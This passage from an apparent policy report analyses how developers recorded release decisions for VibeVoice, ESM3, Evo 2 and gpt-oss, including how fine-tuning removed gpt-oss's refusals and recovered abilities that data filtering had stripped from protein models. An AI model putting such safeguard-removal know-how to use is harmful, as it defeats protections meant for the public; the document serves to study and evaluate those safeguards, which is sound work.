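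A marginal-risk assessment could have started from the results in *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for which 24 people compared the models with four rivals on about an hour of scripted conversation. The 7B model copied voices hardly better than CSM, an existing open model from the company Sesame, scoring 0.692 against 0.685 on an automatic measure of similarity to the sample voice. However, listeners found VibeVoice's conversations much more realistic, rating them 3.71 against 2.89 for CSM. Peng and colleagues used these results only to show quality, and covered misuse in a short general warning about deepfakes and disinformation.

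On 4 or 5 September (accounts differ), Microsoft deleted VibeVoice's 7B weights and took down the code repository. It then restored the repository without the code and added a notice dated 5 September. In the notice, Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

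Microsoft did not say in the notice what the misuse was, how many cases there were or how it had found them. Its condition for restoring the code was also impossible to meet, since people already had copies. A saved version of the page shows that the condition was still there in December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). By 30 May 2026 Microsoft had replaced it with a statement that it had removed the text-to-speech code, but had kept the date of 5 September 2025. The new wording is more realistic, but a reader who sees only the current page would not know that Microsoft had set a condition.

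Microsoft had handled an earlier withdrawal more openly. In 2024 its researchers took down a language model, WizardLM-2, and explained that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. They promised to run the tests and release it again, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. People had already reposted that model too.

### What remained available in 2026

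| Item | September 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B weights | Microsoft deleted them | Third parties still offer copies |
| 1.5B weights | Microsoft left them up | Still on Microsoft's Hugging Face page |
| Text-to-speech code | Microsoft removed it; others had saved it | Absent from Microsoft's repository; available elsewhere |
| Realtime 0.5B model | Not yet released | Available from Microsoft with preset voices |

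One copy of the larger model, *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, was on Hugging Face in August 2026 with instructions for cloning a voice from a recording. Users could get the code to run it from Hugging Face's own software library. The withdrawal probably discouraged some casual users, but determined users could still find the model just by searching for its name.

It is also unclear why Microsoft withdrew the 7B model but kept the 1.5B model. The 7B model copies voices better in long conversations, where the 1.5B model scored only 0.548 for similarity. But on short English clips, which are closer to what a telephone scammer needs, Peng and colleagues reported a similarity score of 0.689 for the 1.5B model and no score for the 7B model. Microsoft's Hugging Face page showed about 255,000 downloads of the 1.5B model by 11 September 2025, and Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection still showed about 35,000 a month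 in July 2026.

The later Realtime model is better evidence that Microsoft had learned something. It starts speaking in about 300 milliseconds, fast enough for a telephone call. Microsoft supplied the voices as ready-made files, partly "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. Anyone can download the model, but Microsoft gates access to this one ability by deciding who gets help adding a voice. The restriction lasts only until someone works out how to make a compatible voice file, so a release record should estimate how hard that would be.

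### How little a better refusal would have taken

Meta could have written a far more useful statement about Voicebox from figures it had already published. An invented version might read:

> Fraudsters could use Voicebox to imitate a victim's relative from a two-second recording. YourTTS, a public model, already allows cruder imitations. Listeners rated the similarity of its voices to the real speakers' at 3.19 out of 5, against 3.71 for Voicebox. In our harder test, the detector missed about a third of clips in which Voicebox had replaced 30% of the speech. We will reconsider in six months, or sooner if someone publishes a model of similar quality.

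The opening sentence is a small threat model. It describes who might do what with the speech model and how, so a bank or telephone company can tell whether the risk concerns them. The comparison with YourTTS lets critics argue that the difference is too small to justify withholding anything. Without a review date, a refusal to release continues by default, as VALL-E 2's did, while related tools improve.

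A full record would also cover the benefits lost by withholding a model. Le and colleagues suggested that Voicebox could give a voice back to people who had lost theirs through illness or surgery, and *VALL-E 2* makes a similar suggestion about people with aphasia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Neither company explained in its statement why it could not offer the model to, for example, a few hospitals.

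### The risk of explaining too much

A developer can object that a detailed threat model also gives criminals instructions, or at least creates what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. The objection is weak against a general description, because telephone scammers already know that a familiar voice helps, and Microsoft itself listed ransom and authentication bypass on VibeVoice's card. It is much stronger against publishing test results. A report that a model fooled a particular bank's voice-identification system, with the recording length and settings that worked best, would save a criminal weeks of experiments.

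Disclosing details of misuse is riskier when a model has been withdrawn than when it was never released. Copies of the 7B model were already circulating when Microsoft posted its notice, so describing a successful fraud would have shown everyone who had a copy that the model could be used for it. The people whose voices were copied may also have wanted privacy. These are good reasons to leave out details, but Microsoft could still have named the kind of misuse and given a rough number of cases.

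The usual approach is to publish a summary and keep a confidential annex. The summary contains the type of misuse and attacker, the comparison with existing tools, the overall result, the decision and the review date. The annex contains the prompts and settings, the names of vulnerable systems and the details of incidents. Only the people who approve the release, and perhaps an outside auditor or a government body, can read the full annex.

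A company can abuse this arrangement by putting whatever embarrasses it in the annex. Salesforce published the Partnership on AI's questions about CTRL but kept its answers private, which is close to having an annex with no summary. It would help if the developer listed in public what kinds of information it has held back and why, and if someone outside the company read the annex and confirmed that the summary is fair. The developer should also send the relevant pages to anyone who can act on them. For example, a bank whose voice-identification system fails the test needs the details before the model is released, so that it has time to add another check.

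## ESM3 and Evo 2: biological models released with data left out

EvolutionaryScale, a US company, published the weights of a small version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, published the weights of its genome model Evo 2 in February 2025. Both developers removed data on dangerous viruses before training the models they released, so that the models would be bad at working with those viruses. This safeguard is part of the weights, so nobody can cut it out as they could the spoken disclaimer in VibeVoice's audio. But researchers have since found that training the model further on the missing data undoes most of the protection at little cost.

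### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 by hiding parts of billions of proteins and having the model fill them in. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA in a genome, much as GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text. Evolution tends to preserve what works, so a model that predicts these letters well has learned something about which changes a protein or gene can tolerate.

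Biologists use such models to judge mutations and to design new molecules. Evo 2 was more than 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in a gene associated with breast cancer. EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein that was only 58% similar to the closest known one.

ESM3 and Evo 2 mostly produce sequences and scores, which are useful only to people who can interpret them and do the laboratory work. A chatbot, by contrast, can explain a dangerous procedure in ordinary language to someone who knows little biology. The people likely to misuse ESM3 and Evo 2 are therefore trained biologists or well-equipped teams. The worry is that a model could help them design something more harmful than nature has produced. Refusals are also harder to apply, because developers can't tell from a sequence what the user wants it for.

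Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports in its survey *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that most biological models are small, with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. It judges that progress depends more on good data than on computing power. That makes training data a natural place for a safeguard.

### ESM3-open: a before-and-after test

EvolutionaryScale trained versions of ESM3 with up to 98 billion parameters, but published the weights of only a 1.4-billion-parameter version, ESM3-open. The company's announcement, *ESM3*, attributes the open release to its commitment to open science, but gives no reason for keeping the larger versions closed. Users of the open model had to agree to non-commercial terms, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

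The most detailed part of the release record is in a supplement to the scientific paper. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, describe three exclusions:

- proteins found only in viruses
- proteins from organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins
- 14% of the keywords that users could have entered to request a type of protein, because they related to viruses or toxins

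The first two exclusions removed 10.6 million sequences, a small fraction of the billions in the training data. EvolutionaryScale also left out a collection of antibody sequences, but Hayes and colleagues mention this separately from the safety measures and don't explain it. A release record should identify which omissions are for safety, since a company may also leave out data for commercial reasons.

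EvolutionaryScale gave outside scientists access to ESM3 and a technical report on its risks. The scientists all agreed that the benefits "greatly outweigh any potential risks". In their account of the review, Hayes and colleagues don't say who the scientists were or how many took part, so it is hard to know how much weight their agreement deserves.

To test the exclusion, the company trained a second model with the same amount of computing and no data removed. In each row below, a higher score is better and 1 is perfect.

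| Test | Without the exclusion | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

ESM3-open did no better on viral mutations than a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another. Hayes and colleagues concluded that the model had essentially no information about how the viral proteins in the test had evolved. But it predicted the shapes of viral proteins almost as well as the unfiltered model did, probably because all proteins fold according to the same physics. Because the exclusion worked well for one ability but barely affected the other, a record should include the effect on each ability separately.

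An older statistical method predicted the effects of viral mutations better than even the unfiltered model. Hayes and colleagues reported this as a performance result, but it is also evidence that the marginal risk was small, at least for that task.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) called it promising that EvolutionaryScale had reused a standard performance test as a safety test. The center noted that developers had very few public methods for assessing the risks of biological models.

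### Evo 2: a fully open release

The Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. In its release statement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the institute said it had excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, and had ensured that Evo 2 "would not return productive answers" to queries about them. This assurance could only cover the model as released. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine and co-author of the Evo 2 paper, advised on responsible release with members of her laboratory.

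A year later, in the post *Evo 2*, the institute said it had confirmed that the exclusion weakened predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to generate proteins of disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". The post gives no scores for either test. By the time of the post, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone.

Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion, because no unfiltered version exists, probably due to the cost of training one. The method used above for Voicebox gives an estimate of about $13 million to train a second copy of the 40-billion-parameter version, compared with about $16,000 for a model the size of ESM3-open. A developer could instead test the exclusion on a pair of smaller models, although the results might not carry over to the full-size one.

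### What happens after further training

*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes fine-tuning as a routine second stage in work with genome models. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 were adapted from an existing model. Excluding data from training therefore has to remain effective after fine-tuning, which many biologists already know how to do.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 and found that leaving out data was not enough protection by itself. In a plain-language summary, Scale AI reported that even before any retraining, the model retained some of the predictive ability that the exclusion was meant to remove, but that its predictions were far too unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily. The remaining ability doesn't necessarily contradict the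 Arc Institute's result, because a model can make weak predictions about viral proteins and still be unable to generate a working one.

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published the most thorough test of durability, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the design of ESM-2, ESM3's predecessor, to train models with and without viral proteins in five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out the viral data made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on others. The effect grew with model size, so a test on small models could underestimate the effect on large ones.

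Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models and recovered almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case cost less than $80 in computing and used about 0.4% as much computation as the original training run. That price excludes skilled labour and the work of finding and preparing data, though they thought the data would be a minor obstacle for protein models.

Excluding data from training is still the most durable safeguard for open weights. Maiwald and colleagues cite studies of language models in which undoing it took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after training. The cost of recovery also rose with model size, and they suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would raise it to only $8,000. That wouldn't deter a well-equipped team, though it might deter a lone amateur,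 who probably couldn't use the model anyway.

Maiwald and colleagues tested only one model design, with a single training run for each combination of model size and training data. They measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and there is no accepted way to estimate one from the other. Restoring a model's scores may therefore add very little danger, particularly if the scores were low to begin with.

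The team also had to decide what to release. It acknowledged that publishing the result could be hazardous, but decided people needed to know that other safeguards were necessary. It withheld the models, the filtered data and the retraining code. Its short ethics statement covers the hazard, the reason for publishing and what the team withheld, which is more than Meta recorded about Voicebox.

### How developers and other researchers responded

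Neither EvolutionaryScale nor the Arc Institute appears to have answered these studies directly. In its 2026 post, the Arc Institute wrote that "further work for model alignment will be needed" as biological models become more capable. Two of Evo 2's authors, Hernandez-Boussard and Jaspreet Pannu, had already co-written a 2025 study, led by James Black, in which retraining improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities.

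EvolutionaryScale's team has since joined Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). Biohub released the team's next protein model, ESMC, on 27 May 2026 (Biohub, 2026). In the model card, *ESMC*, Biohub says its safety team assessed the risks and tested the model on misuse-related tasks before releasing the weights. Biohub restricts requests that involve controlled pathogens and toxins, but only on its own website.

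Biohub lists ESMC's training data sources in the card but doesn't mention excluding any data. If the team did stop excluding data, it would help other developers to know why. The team may have found that the safeguard was too easy to undo, that it limited research too much, or that the test results made it unnecessary.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how to control access to the models. Developers would rate the risk of each tool and check users of the riskier ones more carefully. NTI also wants funders to provide cheap computing so that developers who follow these procedures can host their models. Universities make most biological models, and few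 of them can afford to run a permanent online service.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to control certain infectious-disease data the way institutions already control sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Maiwald and colleagues found some support for controlling data. A model that had not seen one group of viruses learned little about it from the others, so an attacker would need data on that group. But nobody can withdraw data that is already public, so the plan would work best for new data.

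### How many biological models document a safeguard

For its survey, Epoch AI looked for papers about biological models released since September 2024. It used language models to narrow about 34,000 search results to 1,196 models.

| What the developers documented | Share of the 1,196 models |
|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 3.2% |
| A risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| A test for risky abilities | 2.3% |

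In the sample, 95% of the leading general-purpose language models had safeguards, compared with only about 17 (1.4%) of the other models. Roughly six of those 17, including ESM3-open and Evo 2, were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences.

These figures don't show how many dangerous models lack protection, because many of the models design small drug molecules or do other work for which excluding viral data would make little sense. Epoch AI's staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard but read only 72 of the papers closely, so they may have missed some safeguards. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that a catalogue can record whether a developer reports safeguards but not necessarily what the model enables people to do. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes an earlier Epoch AI survey that found safeguards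 in fewer than 3% of models, so documenting safeguards doesn't seem to have become much more common.

### The research that an exclusion gives up

When EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, it unintentionally made a good case against leaving data out of ESM3-open by listing what scientists had achieved with its team's earlier models. BioNTech and InstaDeep had adapted one to monitor COVID variants and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other researchers had used the models to improve antibodies against the virus. ESM3-open is a worse starting point for that kind of work, but the company did not estimate how much worse.

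The drop from 0.28 to 0.17 measures both the protection gained and part of the usefulness lost, because predicting the effects of viral mutations helps with vaccines as well as weapons. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from a US engineering-biology consortium, lists vaccine development among the fields these models could advance and calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk. A vaccine laboratory or an attacker could restore the missing ability by retraining the model, and the easier that is, the less the exclusion hinders legitimate research or prevents misuse.

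A developer that relies on leaving data out should therefore add three entries to its release record. The first should describe the missing data in broad categories and give the effect on each ability, measured against an unfiltered model if the developer can afford one. The second should report what happened when someone retrained the model, including the cost and date, in a test similar to the one OpenAI ran on its open language models in 2025. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing such models, likewise argues that evaluations before release should account for what a model could gain from additional data. The third should name the research that the exclusion hinders and explain how legitimate researchers can still do it.

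Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines a risky ability to a small part of the model, which the developer can then remove. The developer could publish the reduced version and let trusted users work with the full one on the developer's machines, which would lower the risk of a leak like LLaMA's.

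## gpt-oss, 2025: testing the model as an attacker would retrain it

Outside researchers retrained Evo 2 to test its safeguard after the Arc Institute had published the model. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. The model was the larger of two language models whose weights OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Staff removed the model's refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with models that were already available. They also invited outside experts to criticise the method and explained why they rejected some of the advice. OpenAI documented the test results well, but was less clear about how they led to the decision.

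### Two delays and two documents

According to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June he delayed the launch because of a research breakthrough. In July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, explaining the caution by saying that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired.

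Altman did not name the high-risk areas or say what result would end the delay. OpenAI released the models about three and a half weeks later and does not appear to have said which tests the extra time allowed.

Most of the record is in two documents published on the day of release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains the conclusions and the reviewers' advice. The evidence is mainly in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by five OpenAI researchers.

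According to the card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, not counting failed runs, data and salaries. The finished model fits on one high-end chip, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Why a refusal test says little about a downloadable model

OpenAI trained both models to refuse dangerous requests. On a test of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers about 98% to 99% of the time. That result is useful to a company building a customer-service tool on the model, whose users will only type prompts, but someone who has the weights can change the model itself.

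OpenAI's researchers gave the model one further stage of training, which rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not suffer. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model had scored 0 because it declined to answer. The retrained model scored 62.5%, according to a chart in the study. Anyone who took the zero as a measure of the model's knowledge would have badly underestimated the risk.

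The researchers noted that the developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused. The blogger thezvi wrote more bluntly, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, that malicious retraining had historically been ignored. The omission matters more as models improve. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared models before and after removing their safeguards, in two families ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference in dangerous capability grew with the size of the model.

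### The steps of the test

OpenAI calls the method malicious fine-tuning. In outline, it has five steps.

1. **Choose the risk areas.** OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its company-wide policy on severe harm, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The researchers retrained the model for biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third area because the model was far from dangerous there and they doubted that a little more training would change that.
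2. **Describe the attacker.** The imagined attacker has technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker cannot build a comparable model from scratch.
3. **Train for the highest capability.** The researchers used the same in-house reinforcement learning system (training by reward) that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. After removing the refusals, they made one version for biology, which could browse the web, and another for hacking, which could operate a computer.
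4. **Compare with other models.** The open ones were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The closed one was o3, a leading OpenAI model of the time. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from it through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.
5. **Compare with the company's threshold.** A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", enough to let them create a known biological threat. Counterfactual means help they could not have got otherwise.

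OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both areas. In July it had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, so the biology results for gpt-oss mattered most for the release.

The researchers described the training only in general terms and kept the retrained models private. They judged that a general description would help other developers more than it would help attackers.

### Biology: close to o3 on knowledge, behind it in the laboratory

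The study's charts give these scores, in per cent. The retrained gpt-oss could browse the web, as could o3, but the other open models could not.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss retrained | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on know-how (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 20 |
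| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The retrained model came within about a point of o3 on the first two tests but trailed it by 11 and 6.5 points on the two that involve finding out why an experiment failed. Those two are plausibly the better measures of whether a novice could get through the laboratory work, because nobody can fix a failed experiment just by browsing the web.

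OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about the first row. In the study's text, the retrained model scores one point above o3, but in its chart and the model card, o3 scores higher. Zhang also reads the result as a 1.2-point deficit for the retrained model. The difference is too small to affect the decision, but a release record should correct an error in the central comparison.

The scores in the expert column depend on which experts OpenAI chose. The 80% for hands-on know-how comes from taking a group's most common answer to each question. An individual at the 80th percentile of the PhD-level experts scored 63%, which every model in the table beat.

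OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do in biology, because on most tests another open model scored as well or nearly as well. The table supports this conclusion for knowledge. Giving gpt-oss a browser raised its know-how score from 67.0 to 75.4, and the extra biology training added only 0.3 more. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 might well have gained as much from a browser, which would have brought them level with gpt-oss.

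The lead gpt-oss has in the last row is harder to dismiss. Even as released, with no browser and no extra training, it scored 23.0, against 18.4 for the best of the other open models, a difference the researchers reported as statistically significant. A browser added only about a point to gpt-oss's score, so it probably would not have closed the gap for the others. This test was also the least open to cheating, because experts wrote it from protocols that are not online. OpenAI could fairly call the addition small, since all the models scored below the experts, but it was in the skill that matters most.

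SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, tested the models on four more sets of questions. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the retrained model.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect, because o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving, did no better on biology once the researchers had removed its refusals too. They took this as a sign that an attacker could not gain much quickly by putting the biology back. This is weaker evidence than EvolutionaryScale's comparison of ESM3-open with an unfiltered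 version, because o4-mini and gpt-oss are different models. The researchers also acknowledged that restoring the filtered documents might have raised the scores.

### Cybersecurity: little gain from retraining

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level puzzles it had not seen. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was 3 percentage points below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, every model scored 0% without help.

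Removing refusals could not help here because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing did not help much either. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found helped it progress in only 4%. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

An attacker can also simply try again. OpenAI's main score counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. To estimate what more attempts would achieve, the researchers fitted this formula:

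share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, every attempt is independent, and a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the chance is under 10%. With values fitted to gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles.

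Whether 367 attempts are practical depends on the attack. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine can make that many, as the researchers acknowledged, but someone breaking into a live system risks discovery with each one. The researchers called the estimate naive, and it extends a curve far beyond the data, but it is more useful than a statement that the model scored below o3.

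### From the scores to a release

OpenAI reports in the card that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. The study's abstract adds that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Neither document sets out the full argument, but it seems to rest on four premises:

- A well-funded attacker could not make gpt-oss much more capable than OpenAI's own staff did.
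- The retrained model was no more capable overall than o3, which was below High.
- Other open models already offered most of the same ability.
- No other kind of misuse was serious enough to change the answer.

OpenAI's staff had better training software and more experience than nearly any attacker, so their result is a good estimate of what skill can achieve. Their data was more limited. For instance, they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and a state's hacking unit might have many.

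OpenAI stated the attacker's budget loosely, as seven figures, which covers anything from $1 million to nearly $10 million. Renting the computing for gpt-oss-120b's training run would have cost about $4.2 million, so an attacker at the upper end could have paid to train such a model from scratch, and is assumed to lack mainly the expertise. OpenAI did not give the cost of its own retraining run, and left cost estimates for later work. Zhang recommends describing an attacker by six attributes, including skill, money, organisation and time horizon. OpenAI covered skill, equipment and money but set no time limit.

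The person who retrains the model also doesn't have to be the one who misuses it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, raises the possibility that a biology start-up could extensively retrain the model for its own purposes and then publish the weights, which a novice could download for free. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, even though its biology threshold concerns novices.

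The researchers tested gpt-oss with simple set-ups and cited work in which more elaborate software, which divides a task among several copies of a model, did better. They tried three other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four points. But better software might correct failings such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, so the cybersecurity scores are probably the most likely to become outdated. An attacker can run the 2025 weights with 2026 software, but can also now choose a stronger open model. Later tools may therefore make gpt-oss more capable without making its release much more harmful.

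**Coverage of risk areas.** The retraining did not cover fraud, harassment or disinformation, which were OpenAI's main worries about GPT-2. The card reports how well the released model refuses requests for hateful, sexual and illegal content, but retraining can remove those refusals as easily as any others. OpenAI may have thought such harms were too small to decide a release, or already too easy to cause with other open models. It did not record a reason, though one sentence would have been enough. The researchers also retrained only the larger model, which is reasonable because the smaller one is generally weaker.

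OpenAI used o3 both as a marker for the High threshold and as a measure of what attackers already had. The first use depends on the judgement that o3 fell below the threshold. By METR's count, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols, so that judgement depended heavily on a single test. The second use overstates what attackers had, because the version of o3 in the biology tests had no refusals and was not available to the public. People who used the public version had to get past its refusals, on servers where OpenAI could cut them off.

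The open models are a better baseline for marginal risk. The researchers had not retrained them, so the comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But each new open model raises the baseline for the next, which is the "boiling frog" problem again.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the release would add little risk. In the card, OpenAI mentions benefits such as private, low-cost health advice in poorer countries, but does not weigh them against the risk. It also does not explain why it released both model sizes to everyone on the same day, when it had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, or say whether it considered gated access.

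### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before release. It gave them an early draft of the study, private details of the training data and a one-hour meeting with the researchers. The draft contained preliminary results for a retrained o4-mini. OpenAI then took the reviewers' advice into account in its experiments on gpt-oss.

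METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (October 2025) describes a narrow task. A recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the training or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and the published study, but said its conclusions had not changed.

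The reviewers' advice improved the study. OpenAI added training material on finding faults in protocols, the skill in which the model trailed the experts most. It also created the test based on unpublished protocols, which produced the study's most concerning result. METR reports that an earlier version of the published-protocol test had overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. The researchers also stated their assumptions about the attacker more clearly and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability.

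OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It explained why it declined the other three.

| Advice declined | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model produce several answers and use the best | It had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from rerunning the others |
| Drop the published-protocol test from the criteria for High | The test is imperfect but measures something the others miss; wider changes to the criteria were out of scope |
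| Measure how far an open model fills the gaps where closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refuse the mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little |

The last reason is correct about the tests but doesn't answer the reviewer's question. An attacker who gets most of what they need from a closed model may want an open one only for the few steps that the closed one refuses. If the tests contain hardly any such steps, they cannot measure how much the open model helps with them, and that help may be the main thing an open release adds.

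The published counts are slightly inconsistent. METR submitted 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Subtracting these from OpenAI's totals leaves five recommendations from the other reviewers, but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged or split some items. OpenAI also said it adopted nine of METR's recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight, presumably because METR counted one as only partly addressed. Publishing the full list would have resolved both discrepancies.

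The partly addressed item was a request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides by "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the High threshold. That safety margin is what someone deciding on an irreversible release most needs to know. OpenAI has a case for secrecy if attackers could learn from the thresholds which skills matter most, but it could still have shown them to reviewers who had already signed a non-disclosure agreement.

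### After the release

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed model. OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. GPT-5 was more capable than gpt-oss, so the two ratings may be consistent. But a precautionary High rating for a closed model only means adding safeguards on OpenAI's servers, while for gpt-oss it could have meant cancelling the release. OpenAI did not record whether it applied the same precautionary standard to gpt-oss.

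In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models based on gpt-oss that check content against a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* advises against using them as chatbots, but the company tested them in conversation because anyone could use them that way. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* describes conversational attacks that Cisco ran on the models for the same reason. Both companies tested the models as released. Someone who wanted a more dangerous version could start from the original gpt-oss, so the 2025 study is still the more relevant evidence about retraining.

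The study changed when it appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The abstract on OpenAI's page for the study still links the results to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the conference version, the results instead led the researchers to believe that the new harm from releasing it was limited. The evidence is much the same, but a reader who finds only the later version will not learn that this evidence contributed to the decision.

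Other developers have adopted the approach, including those of the open model Inkling, who used a similar test in 2026. Closed models have meanwhile become much more capable than o3. OpenAI now treats even GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its faster models, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on a biology test SecureBio had also used for gpt-oss, about nine points above GPT-5.5 and higher than every human expert tested.

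The researchers had expected something like this. They wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as training a model to resist being retrained for certain tasks.

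## Inkling, 2026: a release judged against existing open models

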